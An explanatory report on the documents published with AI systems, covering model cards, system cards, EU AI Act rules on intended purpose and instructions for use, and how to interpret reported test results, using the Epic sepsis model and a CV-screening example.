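# How the documents and test reports published with AI systems describe intended use and risk controls

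## What documents come with an AI system, and whom are they for?

When developers release an AI system, they usually publish documents describing what it is for, how it did in tests, and what they have done about its risks. These documents have names like model card, system card and instructions for use, and range from a page or two to hundreds of pages. Researchers, mostly at technology companies, proposed the main formats as voluntary practice between 2018 and 2022, and lawmakers in the EU and California have since added compulsory ones.

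AI systems need documents because their developers know more about them than the people who buy them, use them or are affected by them. Take an alert that warns hospital staff that a patient may be getting worse. The company that builds it is the developer (EU law uses the word "provider"). The hospital that buys it is the deployer, the nurse who sees the warning is the user, and the patient is the affected person, who may never learn that software was involved. The developer knows which patients' records were used to build the alert, how often it was wrong in testing, and which kinds of patients it was never tested on. The hospital, the nurse and the patient know only what the developer tells them and what they learn when something goes wrong.

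For years, people usually learned about an AI system's flaws only after its release. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes commercial products whose systematic errors came to light only when the people affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. Later tests of three commercial gender classifiers, cited in *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), showed near-perfect results on lighter-skinned men and error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women. A company buying one of those classifiers had little chance of knowing this. According to *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, the documentation that came with such products, if any, contained very little about performance, intended use or pitfalls.

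Buyers who are given the facts about an AI system may still not know how to interpret them. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM Research, pointed out that AI services are mostly built by data scientists and mostly bought by ordinary software developers. It gave this as one reason for a standard format, like the nutrition label on food.

### Models and systems

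A document can describe a model or a system, which are easy to confuse. A language model consists of a network design and a large set of numbers, fixed by training, that the network uses to turn one text into another. Suppose a phone company wants to use a model to answer its customers. It writes instructions for the model (be brief, never promise a refund above 50 euros) and connects tools that let it look up an account or issue a credit. It also adds a filter that blocks abusive messages, a chat window, and a way to hand the conversation to a human. The model and these additions together form a system, in this case a customer-service agent.

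Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They define a model as trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for input and output. They reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary ambiguous. Their definition at least roughly matches EU law. Under recital 97 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, whose text appears in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components such as a user interface. The European Commission expects that AI agents will typically count as systems for that reason.

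The roles differ for the model and the system. The AI company that trained the model is the model's developer. The phone company built the agent around that model, so it is the system's developer, and it is also the deployer because it runs the system. If it had bought a finished agent from a vendor, it would be only the deployer.

Test results for the model don't necessarily apply to the agent. The phone company can raise the refund limit from 50 euros to 5,000 without changing the model. The model's documentation would still be accurate, but a single mistaken refund could cost up to 100 times as much. More generally, Arnold and colleagues noted that safe components can form an unsafe system, and that it may also be possible to build a safe system from unsafe components. Many safeguards also exist only at the system level, so documentation of the model alone would omit them. OpenAI's April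 2026 document for an image generator, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, describes text classifiers that block a request before generation begins, image classifiers that block unsuitable uploads, and a final check on the finished picture before the user sees it.

The distinction between a model and the system built on it has already mattered in court. In China, the developers of an application called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the system's developer rather than the underlying model's because system-level components had elicited the output. Documentation has not always reflected this distinction. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, noted in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) that Google had released a card for its PaLM 2 model but nothing for Bard, the chatbot that ran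 on it.

### The original model card

Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They suggested nine sections:

1. Model details: who built the model, when, which version and type it is, the licence, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
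3. Factors: whatever might change performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera, or the lighting.
4. Metrics: the measures of error, the reasons for choosing them, and any threshold at which a score becomes a decision.
5. Evaluation data: the datasets behind the test results, and why the developer picked them.
6. Training data: the same details where possible, or at least how the data divide across groups.
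7. Quantitative analyses: the results, broken down by the chosen factors.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and who might suffer them, and steps taken to reduce them.
9. Caveats and recommendations: groups missing from the test data, for instance, or further tests that someone should run.

Unlike an ordinary specification sheet, the model card proposed in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" breaks results down by group. The paper calls for error rates for each group and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible. To explain why combinations matter, it cites a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have done so because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory jobs. But the secretaries were all white women,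 and the Black factory workers were all men. Similarly, a classifier can have acceptable average error rates for women and for darker-skinned people but still fail on darker-skinned women.

Developers also have to decide which errors to report. People who run a surveillance system may care most about the faces it misses, while people under surveillance care about false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommended listing all the error types and explaining which ones the developer prioritized.

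"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives two worked examples, one of which is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The intended uses are mostly for fun, such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures or finding happy photos in an album, but they also include describing images to blind people. Detecting emotion is out of scope because the people who labelled the training photos judged how a face looked, not what the person felt. The card reports four kinds of error for younger and older men and women. The false discovery rate, the share of faces marked as smiling that are not, is higher for older men than for the other groups. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, so the model misses more of their real smiles. The paper concludes that the model might not suit a diverse audience and that it works best where finding a smile matters more than noticing its absence.

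The same card lists race and skin type among the factors likely to matter but gives no results for either, because the test photos (of celebrities, from a public dataset called CelebA) had no such labels. Errors on darker skin partly prompted the proposal, but its example couldn't measure them. Readers can spot this gap because the format lists the factors that matter separately from the factors tested.

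Model cards caught on. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing open models, adopted them. It is less clear how well they serve all their intended readers. Mitchell and colleagues included affected people among those readers and hoped they might use a card to pursue remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better. The smile card gives this concern some support, because a man whose face the model misreads would have to learn what a false discovery rate is before he could use the card. A card's reliability also depends on its writer's honesty. Mitchell and colleagues conceded this, thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits as well.

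### Datasheets, FactSheets and system cards

Before model cards, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets. They took the idea from electronics, where, they observed, even the simplest component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet has seven groups of questions, on motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the job, because the datasheet was meant partly to make the dataset's creators think about what they were doing while they could still change it.

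Arnold and colleagues proposed the FactSheet for the finished service that a customer buys. A speech translation service might combine one model that recognises words, another that translates them and a third that speaks the result, and the customer deals with none of these directly. The researchers adapted the FactSheet from the supplier's declaration of conformity, used in industries such as telecommunications, in which a supplier states in writing that a product meets a standard, often based on its own tests. The FactSheet covers performance and intended use, and adds security and a history of how the supplier built the service. The researchers were wary of letting suppliers choose the tests, since suppliers might pick flattering conditions, and wanted common testing standards.

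Meta introduced the system card in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). The company argued that model cards give an incomplete picture because the same model can do different work in different systems. A model that recognises what is in an image might help remove harmful posts in one system and help choose which posts people see in another. Meta's pilot card covered how Instagram ranks its feed, and the company hoped that both experts and non-experts would understand it. By June 2023 Meta had published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram.

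OpenAI then used the name for something rather different. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mainly describes hazards, such as false but convincing text or help with illegal acts, and what OpenAI did about them. It counts as a system document because it often covers measures outside the model, such as usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Developers of general-purpose models have kept this sense of the term, but loosely. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), an essay from The AI Research Center, warns that "system card" is still not a standard label, since one organisation may use it for the architecture of an application and another for a family of models and the decision to release them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared documents from five leading developers and found major differences in scope, depth and structure.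 For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 document had the most extensive safety testing, while Meta's Llama 4 document gave more weight to environmental footprint.

### The documents in use in 2026

These formats are voluntary, but some laws now require documentation. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report from developers when they release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models), and a system card can serve as that report. The EU's AI Act requires developers of systems for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, to give deployers instructions for use and to keep a technical file for the authorities. The deadline for the main group of high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper.

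| Document | Who writes it | For whom | When | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The dataset's creators | Developers choosing data for training or testing | While collecting the data, and again for each new version | Usually, if the dataset is |
| Model card | The model's developer | Developers and deployers choosing a model | At the release of each version | Usually |
| System card | The developer of a general-purpose model or AI product | Researchers, deployers and policymakers; sometimes ordinary users | At release | Yes |
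| Evaluation report | Whoever ran the test, inside or outside the company | Anyone checking a particular claim | After the test | Sometimes |
| Transparency report (California) | The developer of a frontier model | The public and state officials | At release | Yes |
| Instructions for use (EU) | The developer of a high-risk system | Deployers | On delivery of the system | Deployers receive them |
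| Technical file (EU) | The developer of a high-risk system | Regulators | Before the system goes on sale | No |

Most people will never see the technical file. According to NTIA's summary of the Act while it was still a proposal, the required information includes the sources of the training data, the system's architecture and general logic, the testing procedures, and the limits of the system's capabilities. Some of that could help an attacker or a competitor, which is the usual reason for restricting it. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) therefore distinguishes documentation from transparency. A company can keep complete records of a system and publish none of them, or publish a polished card that omits the most relevant information in those records.

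### Purposes and readers

A reader may use one of these documents to choose a system, use it safely, audit it, or hold its maker to account. Someone choosing a system needs figures they can compare across products. A nurse using the hospital alert needs to know when not to trust it, preferably in one sentence. An auditor needs to know the exact version of the system and enough about the tests to question them.

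Documents alone are not enough to hold a developer to account. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* describes a chain in which disclosures support independent evaluations, which in turn lead to consequences such as liability. But disclosures may support evaluations less well than they appear to. Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *PASTA*, write that most regulatory audits of AI systems rely on documentation as their main evidence, and that existing templates stress technical capabilities over legal obligations.

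The GPT-4 system card is more useful to researchers studying the model's risks than to companies choosing a model. OpenAI examined GPT-4-early, which had minimal safety measures, and GPT-4-launch, which had the full set. It often used the early version to discuss risks, because the underlying hazards were visible there. It also told readers that it had picked examples by hand to illustrate particular dangers. These choices are sensible for a researcher asking what such a model could do without its safeguards. But a phone company choosing a model for its customer-service agent would be buying the launch version, and would need to know how often that version gets things wrong, which hand-picked examples don't show. The card also excludes custom fine-tuning from its scope, so it wouldn't cover a version the company fine-tuned on its own data.

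Winecoff and Bogen, who reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies, concluded that no single form of documentation can serve every group equally well. Technical reports of more than 50 pages are valuable to AI researchers but may be inaccessible to non-specialists, and a document written to satisfy a compliance rule may give a deployer little practical guidance. One response is to write separate versions for different groups. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Brooks, Huang and Mace, 2024) proposed short plain-language cards just for policymakers.

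Separate versions have drawbacks too. In *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues argue that documentation should be comparable (in a consistent format across products), legible (clear to its intended audience), actionable (of practical use to that audience) and robust (kept up to date). They acknowledge that these aims can conflict. A shared format makes comparison easier but leaves less room for details specific to one system. Documentation for a tool that looks for cancer in scans needs to give the rate of missed cancers prominently, while overall accuracy may be enough for a spam filter, where losing a real email can be as bad as letting junk through. Tailoring a document to its audience makes it more useful to them but harder to compare with others. Every extra version must also be revised when the system changes, and Chmielinski and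 colleagues observe that documentation is often neglected without organisational support.

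## How should a document say what a system is meant to do?

Test results are hard to interpret without knowing what the system is for. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so if the developer describes that purpose vaguely, nobody can say whether the system works.

A usable statement of intended use covers the task, the users, the people affected, the inputs, the operating conditions, what the output means, what a human must do with it, the uses the developer rules out, and the conditions in which the system is known to fail. Leaving one out can cause harm. For example, if the developer of a hospital alert doesn't mention that the software needs hourly blood pressure readings, a ward that takes readings twice a day may install it, trust it and get its warnings too late.

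### A CV-screening tool, described twice

In this invented example, a developer sells a tool to employers with one sentence: "Our AI helps you find the best candidates faster."

A recruiter can't tell from this description whether a high score means that an applicant has the right qualifications, resembles people the company hired before, or will do the job well. Nor can the recruiter tell whether it is acceptable to reject the lower-scoring half of applicants without reading their applications. An auditor can't test the claim, because almost any result is compatible with "helps".

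The developer could write this instead:

| Item | Specification | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | For one vacancy, compare each CV with up to ten requirements that the employer has written, and put the CVs in order for reading. | Change only the name on a CV. The order should stay the same. |
| Users | Recruiters who have completed a two-hour course and have the authority to ignore the score. | Compare the account holders with the training records. |
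| Affected people | Adults applying for office jobs in Ireland. The developer has not tested the tool on applicants for apprenticeships or manual jobs. | Look up which vacancies the employer has used it for. |
| Inputs | CVs in English, as text files of up to four pages. No scans, photographs or video. | Upload a scan. The tool should refuse it. |
| Operating conditions | Vacancies with 30 to 300 applicants. The employer fixes the requirements before uploading the first CV. | Check the dates of any changes to the requirements. |
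| Meaning of the output | A score from 0 to 100: the percentage of requirements for which the tool found evidence in the CV. It does not predict how well someone will do the job. | Count the requirements by hand for a sample of CVs. |
| Human action | A recruiter reads every CV before rejecting the applicant. The score decides only the order of reading. | Search the logs for applicants whose CVs nobody opened. |
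| Uses ruled out | Automatic rejection, decisions on promotion or dismissal, and judgements of personality or health. | See whether the settings allow these uses and whether the advertising promotes them. |
| Known failures | The tool often misses qualifications in two-column CVs, and foreign degrees with unfamiliar names. Error rates for both are in the test report. | Submit the same CV in one column and in two, and compare the scores. |

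A recruiter with this table knows that an excellent applicant may score 40 if their CV has an unusual layout. But the specification is less attractive to buyers, so a sales team might well prefer the slogan. If recruiters have to read every CV anyway, the tool saves less time than the slogan suggests.

Two recruiters could still disagree about whether running a school sports club is evidence of "experience managing people", so an auditor would also need examples of what the developer counts as evidence.

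### What EU law requires

The AI Act has the most detailed legal specification of such a statement. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use the developer intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The definition covers what the developer says in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials and statements. The developer of the CV tool therefore couldn't forbid automatic rejection in the instructions while promising on its website to cut 300 applicants to five before anyone opened a CV, because the definition covers the website too.

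The purpose also determines whether the strictest rules apply. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, ask developers to describe the system's functions while "leaving no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use". Although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, they are the most detailed guide so far to how regulators will read a statement of purpose.

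Small differences in purpose can change a system's classification. In the European Commission's draft examples, software that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a human recruiter is exempt, because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the software chooses the required qualifications itself, it is high-risk. Converting CVs to another file format may count as preparatory work, but scoring applicants' suitability does not. A ranking tool much like the invented one is still high-risk even if recruiters can override its scores, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. Adding a human reviewer isn't enough to take a system out of the high-risk category, because the system's purpose stays the same.

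The instructions for use of a high-risk system must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", in the words of *Article 13*. Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents. In plain words, they are:

1. Who the developer is and how to contact them, or their representative in the EU if they have one.
2. The intended purpose.
3. The accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer found in testing and that deployers can expect, with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them.
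4. Known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, whether people use it as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way.
5. Where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. The CV tool might highlight the line in which it found a qualification.
6. When appropriate, how the system performs for particular people or groups.
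7. When appropriate, what the input data should look like, and other relevant information about the data behind the system's training and testing.
8. Where applicable, how to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
9. Any changes to the system that the developer planned in advance and included in the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.
10. The arrangements for human oversight, including technical features that help people interpret the output.
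11. The computing power and hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance, including software updates.
12. Where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

Items 5 to 8 and item 12 include qualifiers such as "when appropriate", which give developers some room to leave information out. The most important information they might omit is results for different groups. The developer of a CV tool would struggle to justify omitting these results, because the European Commission's draft warns that ranking software could rank women, men or candidates with disabilities lower.

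The list doesn't expressly require developers to state which uses are ruled out. *Recital 72*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for examples of limitations and of "intended and precluded uses" where appropriate, and for developers to take account of what their deployers are likely to know. Recitals help courts interpret the law but don't create duties on their own, so the obligation to state precluded uses is weaker than the obligation to state intended ones.

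### Deployers and changes of purpose

The instructions also bind the customer, because *Article 26*, paragraph 1, requires deployers of high-risk systems to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to make sure they use them in accordance with the instructions. An employer whose recruiters reject unopened CVs would be breaking the law if the instructions contain the specification above, but probably not if they only say to find the best candidates faster.

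Several other duties depend on the same document. Deployers must monitor the system using the instructions. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who gets into trouble for overruling the score doesn't have that authority, even if it is written in the instructions.

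A deployer's duties go beyond following the instructions. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and promptly inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. Job applicants have a right to know that an employer is using such a system to make or assist decisions about them, but Article 26 doesn't entitle them to see the instructions.

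A deployer can also take on the developer's legal role. Under *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. Suppose an employer buys a general writing assistant to draft emails and then starts ranking job applicants with it. The employer would then have to meet the same obligations as a company that sells recruitment software, including testing and documentation, for a product it didn't build and may not be able to inspect.

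*How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, an article from CEE Legal Matters, gives a harder, hypothetical case in which Microsoft's acceptable-use policy forbids customers from using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but an employee at a company does so anyway. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls the rules potentially a "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. Article 25 doesn't specify whether one employee breaking the employer's rules is enough to change the system's intended purpose.

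It is also unclear what happens when a deployer finds a second high-risk use for a system that is already high-risk, such as using the CV tool to choose whom to dismiss. The provision on changes of purpose covers only systems that were not high-risk before. Another covers "substantial modification", which can include a change to the system that alters its assessed purpose, but an employer might change only the question it asks the tool. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on the division of responsibilities.

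The original developer has to help a new provider. Under amendments adopted in 2026, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the original developer has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. In the Copilot case, the prohibition could leave the employer with a provider's obligations and no right to the information needed to meet them.

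### General-purpose models

A general-purpose chatbot can summarise a contract, plan a holiday or rank 200 CVs. Its developer can't fill in the table above, because the task, the affected people and the inputs depend on what each user types. Even if the developer wrote a table for each of the thousand most common uses, people would find others within days. Known failures are especially hard to list, since a model may handle English CVs well but misread Hungarian ones without anyone having checked.

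Under the draft guidelines, if a developer's materials present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The system is then high-risk. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service doesn't prevent this classification if the developer's examples or marketing promote that use. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, advises companies to pay close attention to how they describe such systems.

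Developers of general-purpose models mostly publish rules and descriptions of behaviour instead. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. It typically prohibits uses such as fraud and harassment, and may attach conditions to sensitive uses such as hiring. A behaviour specification describes how the developer wants the model to act. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, covers whose instructions a model should follow when the user of a product built on it, the business that built the product and OpenAI want different things. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have.

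A recruiter who wants to rank CVs with a chatbot would get only limited help from these documents. The usage policy may show whether the developer allows this, but not whether the ranking will be any good, because a policy sets rules for users and doesn't describe how well the model performs. A use may be missing from the prohibited list only because the developer saw no great danger in it. For example, a policy is unlikely to forbid adding up a long column of figures, whether or not the model can do it correctly.

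Behaviour specifications give people a better idea of what to expect, and an auditor can test them. If a specification gives a business's instructions priority over a user's on some point, the auditor can write conflicting instructions and see which ones the model follows. But a specification is only a target, and readers need test results to know how often the model meets it. Most of it also covers how the model should behave more than how well it should perform a task, so a model could be honest, polite and careful with private data and still rank applicants badly.

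The gap is easier to close for a product built on top of the model. A company that builds a CV-screening tool around a general-purpose model can choose the task, restrict the inputs and test the result, so it can write the full specification, though it will need facts about the model to do so. Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. When a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot, there is no company in between to write a specification for that use.

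### Do lists of excluded uses shift the blame?

A developer can easily exclude a use that it knows customers will pursue, sell to them anyway, and cite the exclusion when someone gets hurt. The user then appears to be at fault, though they may never have read the exclusion. The exemption in Article 25 makes this worse, because a developer that writes the right exclusion also avoids the duty to share what it knows about the system's failures.

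On this question, the AI Act mainly requires developers of high-risk systems to consider misuse as well as intended use. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. *Recital 65* uses the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour" and says that the instructions should include the resulting risks. *Article 9* requires developers to evaluate those risks, first removing or reducing them through design and then adding controls for any that remain. Developers must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

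In the CV example, a recruiter with 300 applications and one afternoon will predictably reject the low scorers without reading their CVs. Under Article 9, the developer should try to prevent this before turning to a written instruction such as "do not reject unread CVs". It could first redesign the tool so that the reject button works only after the recruiter has opened the CV, then add a control that notifies the employer when someone is rejecting an applicant every four seconds. The developer would still need to include the written instruction alongside these measures.

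This answer is persuasive for the CV tool, although the law leaves some doubt about how much developers must do. The law firm White & Case complained in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the definition of foreseeable misuse doesn't explain whose intention sets the purpose. Article 3(12) seems to settle that point, since it refers to the use the provider intends. Article 9 is a harder problem because it requires developers to evaluate the risks of misuse, but the step that requires protective measures refers back to the risks of intended use. Recital 65 describes a broader duty that includes measures against both, though it doesn't require developers to give a system extra training specifically for misuse.

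Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but gives no threshold. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a law article, proposes borrowing a test from safety regulation, under which risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. The reject button would probably pass that test, because it is cheap to build and prevents an obvious misuse.

Article 9 offers much weaker protection for chatbots because it applies only to high-risk systems. The draft guidelines suggest that a chatbot stays outside that category if its developer clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. They make no express exception for cases where many customers predictably ignore the exclusion. The developer then has no duty under Article 9 to make CV screening harder or safer. An employer that uses the chatbot to screen CVs anyway may become the provider,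 and its only documentation for that use would be the original developer's prohibition.

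## What must a reported test contain before a user can rely on it?

A specification like the one for the CV tool tells an auditor what to test. The buyer then has to interpret the results, which is hard even when the system has only one job, such as flagging patients who may have sepsis or images that may show child abuse. (General-purpose models have no single job, and testing them raises further problems.)

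Most single-task systems give each case a score. The developer or the deployer chooses a decision threshold, and the system raises an alert when a score reaches it. Four quantities describe what happens next:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the system correctly leaves alone. A specificity of 83% means a false-positive rate of 17%.
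- Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the condition.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that have the condition.

Lowering the threshold at which a system flags someone raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. A system that flags everyone has 100% sensitivity, so a sensitivity figure means little without the specificity at the same threshold.

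A nurse who receives an alert mostly wants to know the PPV, because it is the chance that this patient is really ill. Anyone can derive it from the other three quantities. Suppose a hospital has N patients and the prevalence is p. Then pN patients have the condition, and the system correctly flags sensitivity × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N patients don't have it, and the system wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)N of those. The PPV is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts. N appears in every term, so it cancels:

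PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Prevalence depends on the hospital and its patients, so a developer can't promise every customer the same PPV.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and patients need treatment quickly. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from their health record. Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

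Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because the AUC combines all possible alert thresholds, a hospital can't use it to work out how many alerts to expect or how many will be right.

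Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested Epic's sepsis prediction model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. They identified sepsis using public health surveillance criteria, and diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. They counted only scores from before the sepsis began and set the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

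The AUC was 0.63. These are the counts at the threshold of 6, some of them worked out from the published totals:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was therefore 33%, the specificity 83% and the prevalence 6.6%. Putting these into the formula gives:

PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ [(0.33 × 0.066) + (0.17 × 0.934)] = 0.0218 ÷ 0.1806 = 12%

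This matches the 843 correct alerts out of 6,971 in the table. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and they would still have missed two-thirds of the cases. A patient picked at random had a 6.6% chance of sepsis, so an alert raised that chance by only about five percentage points.

Wong and colleagues calculated that clinicians who responded every time a score reached the threshold would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis developing in the next four hours. Many of the correct alerts also added little, because only 183 of the 843 patients correctly flagged did not get antibiotics in good time.

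Other common measures would have made the model look better. Of the patients it didn't flag, 95% didn't have sepsis, but that is only slightly higher than the 93% of all patients who didn't have it. Overall accuracy, the share of all stays that the model classified correctly, was 80%, compared with 93% for a model that never raised an alert.

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and the 0.63 comes from how the predictions were scored. When Wong and colleagues scored each prediction separately, checking whether sepsis followed within a period of 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76, close to the bottom of Epic's range. Neither method is wrong, but the 0.63 is more useful to a hospital that wants to know which of its patients will get sepsis during their stay.

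### What Epic and later researchers did

Epic objected that the Michigan study left out the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before they switch the model on, but it changed the model in 2022. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022), an article by Casey Ross in STAT, reports that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, and made the model rely less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that uses the order as evidence can score well in a test without giving the doctor any new information.

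Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how the timing of predictions affected test results in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using more than 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. When they included predictions from the whole stay, the Epic model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they included only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model did about as well as chance when they included only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, an early sign that staff suspect infection. A developer could honestly report the 87% even though most of the alerts behind it would come too late to help.

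*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer and colleagues, 2024) reported a specificity of 95%, much better than Michigan's 83%, but a sensitivity of only 15% and a PPV of only 7.6%. Sepsis was rarer among these patients, so even a small false-positive rate produced many more false alerts than correct ones.

An alert with modest accuracy can still be useful if staff respond to it well. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department. Doctors and pharmacists received the Epic model's warnings for about half of the 598 patients. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital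 over the next four weeks. This is better evidence of benefit than any AUC, because the trial measured patient outcomes. But it covered one department where pharmacists also received the alerts, so a hospital that sends them only to busy nurses can't assume it will get the same result.

### Rare targets

About one in 15 of the Michigan patients had sepsis. Many systems look for something far rarer, and false positives then matter much more. Take an invented image classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and suppose it checks a million images for child sexual abuse material:

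| Share of images that show abuse | Correct flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The classifier is the same in every row. The first row resembles a test set that the developer built with equal numbers of abusive and harmless images, and the last might resemble a service where people mostly upload holiday photos. With a false-positive rate of 1%, that service would ban about 111 innocent people for each offender if it banned every flagged user. For half of its flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

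Human reviewers can catch these mistakes by looking at the images, but a platform with 10,000 flags may not have enough trained staff. A platform can therefore use the PPV on its own images to work out how many reviewers it needs.

### OpenAI's card for an image classifier

Platforms find known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints of uploads with those of images that investigators have already verified. This method can't find new images, so platforms also use classifiers, which estimate how likely an image is to show abuse. In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (April 2026), François, Mitchell and colleagues complained that fewer than five such classifiers were on sale and that buyers knew very little about them. Some developers train classifiers on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, and these products can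 miss abuse where the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. Buyers typically couldn't find out which kind a product was.

OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its classifier on 16 November, the same day it offered the tool free to vetted organisations. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, calls the card the first for any classifier of this material in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

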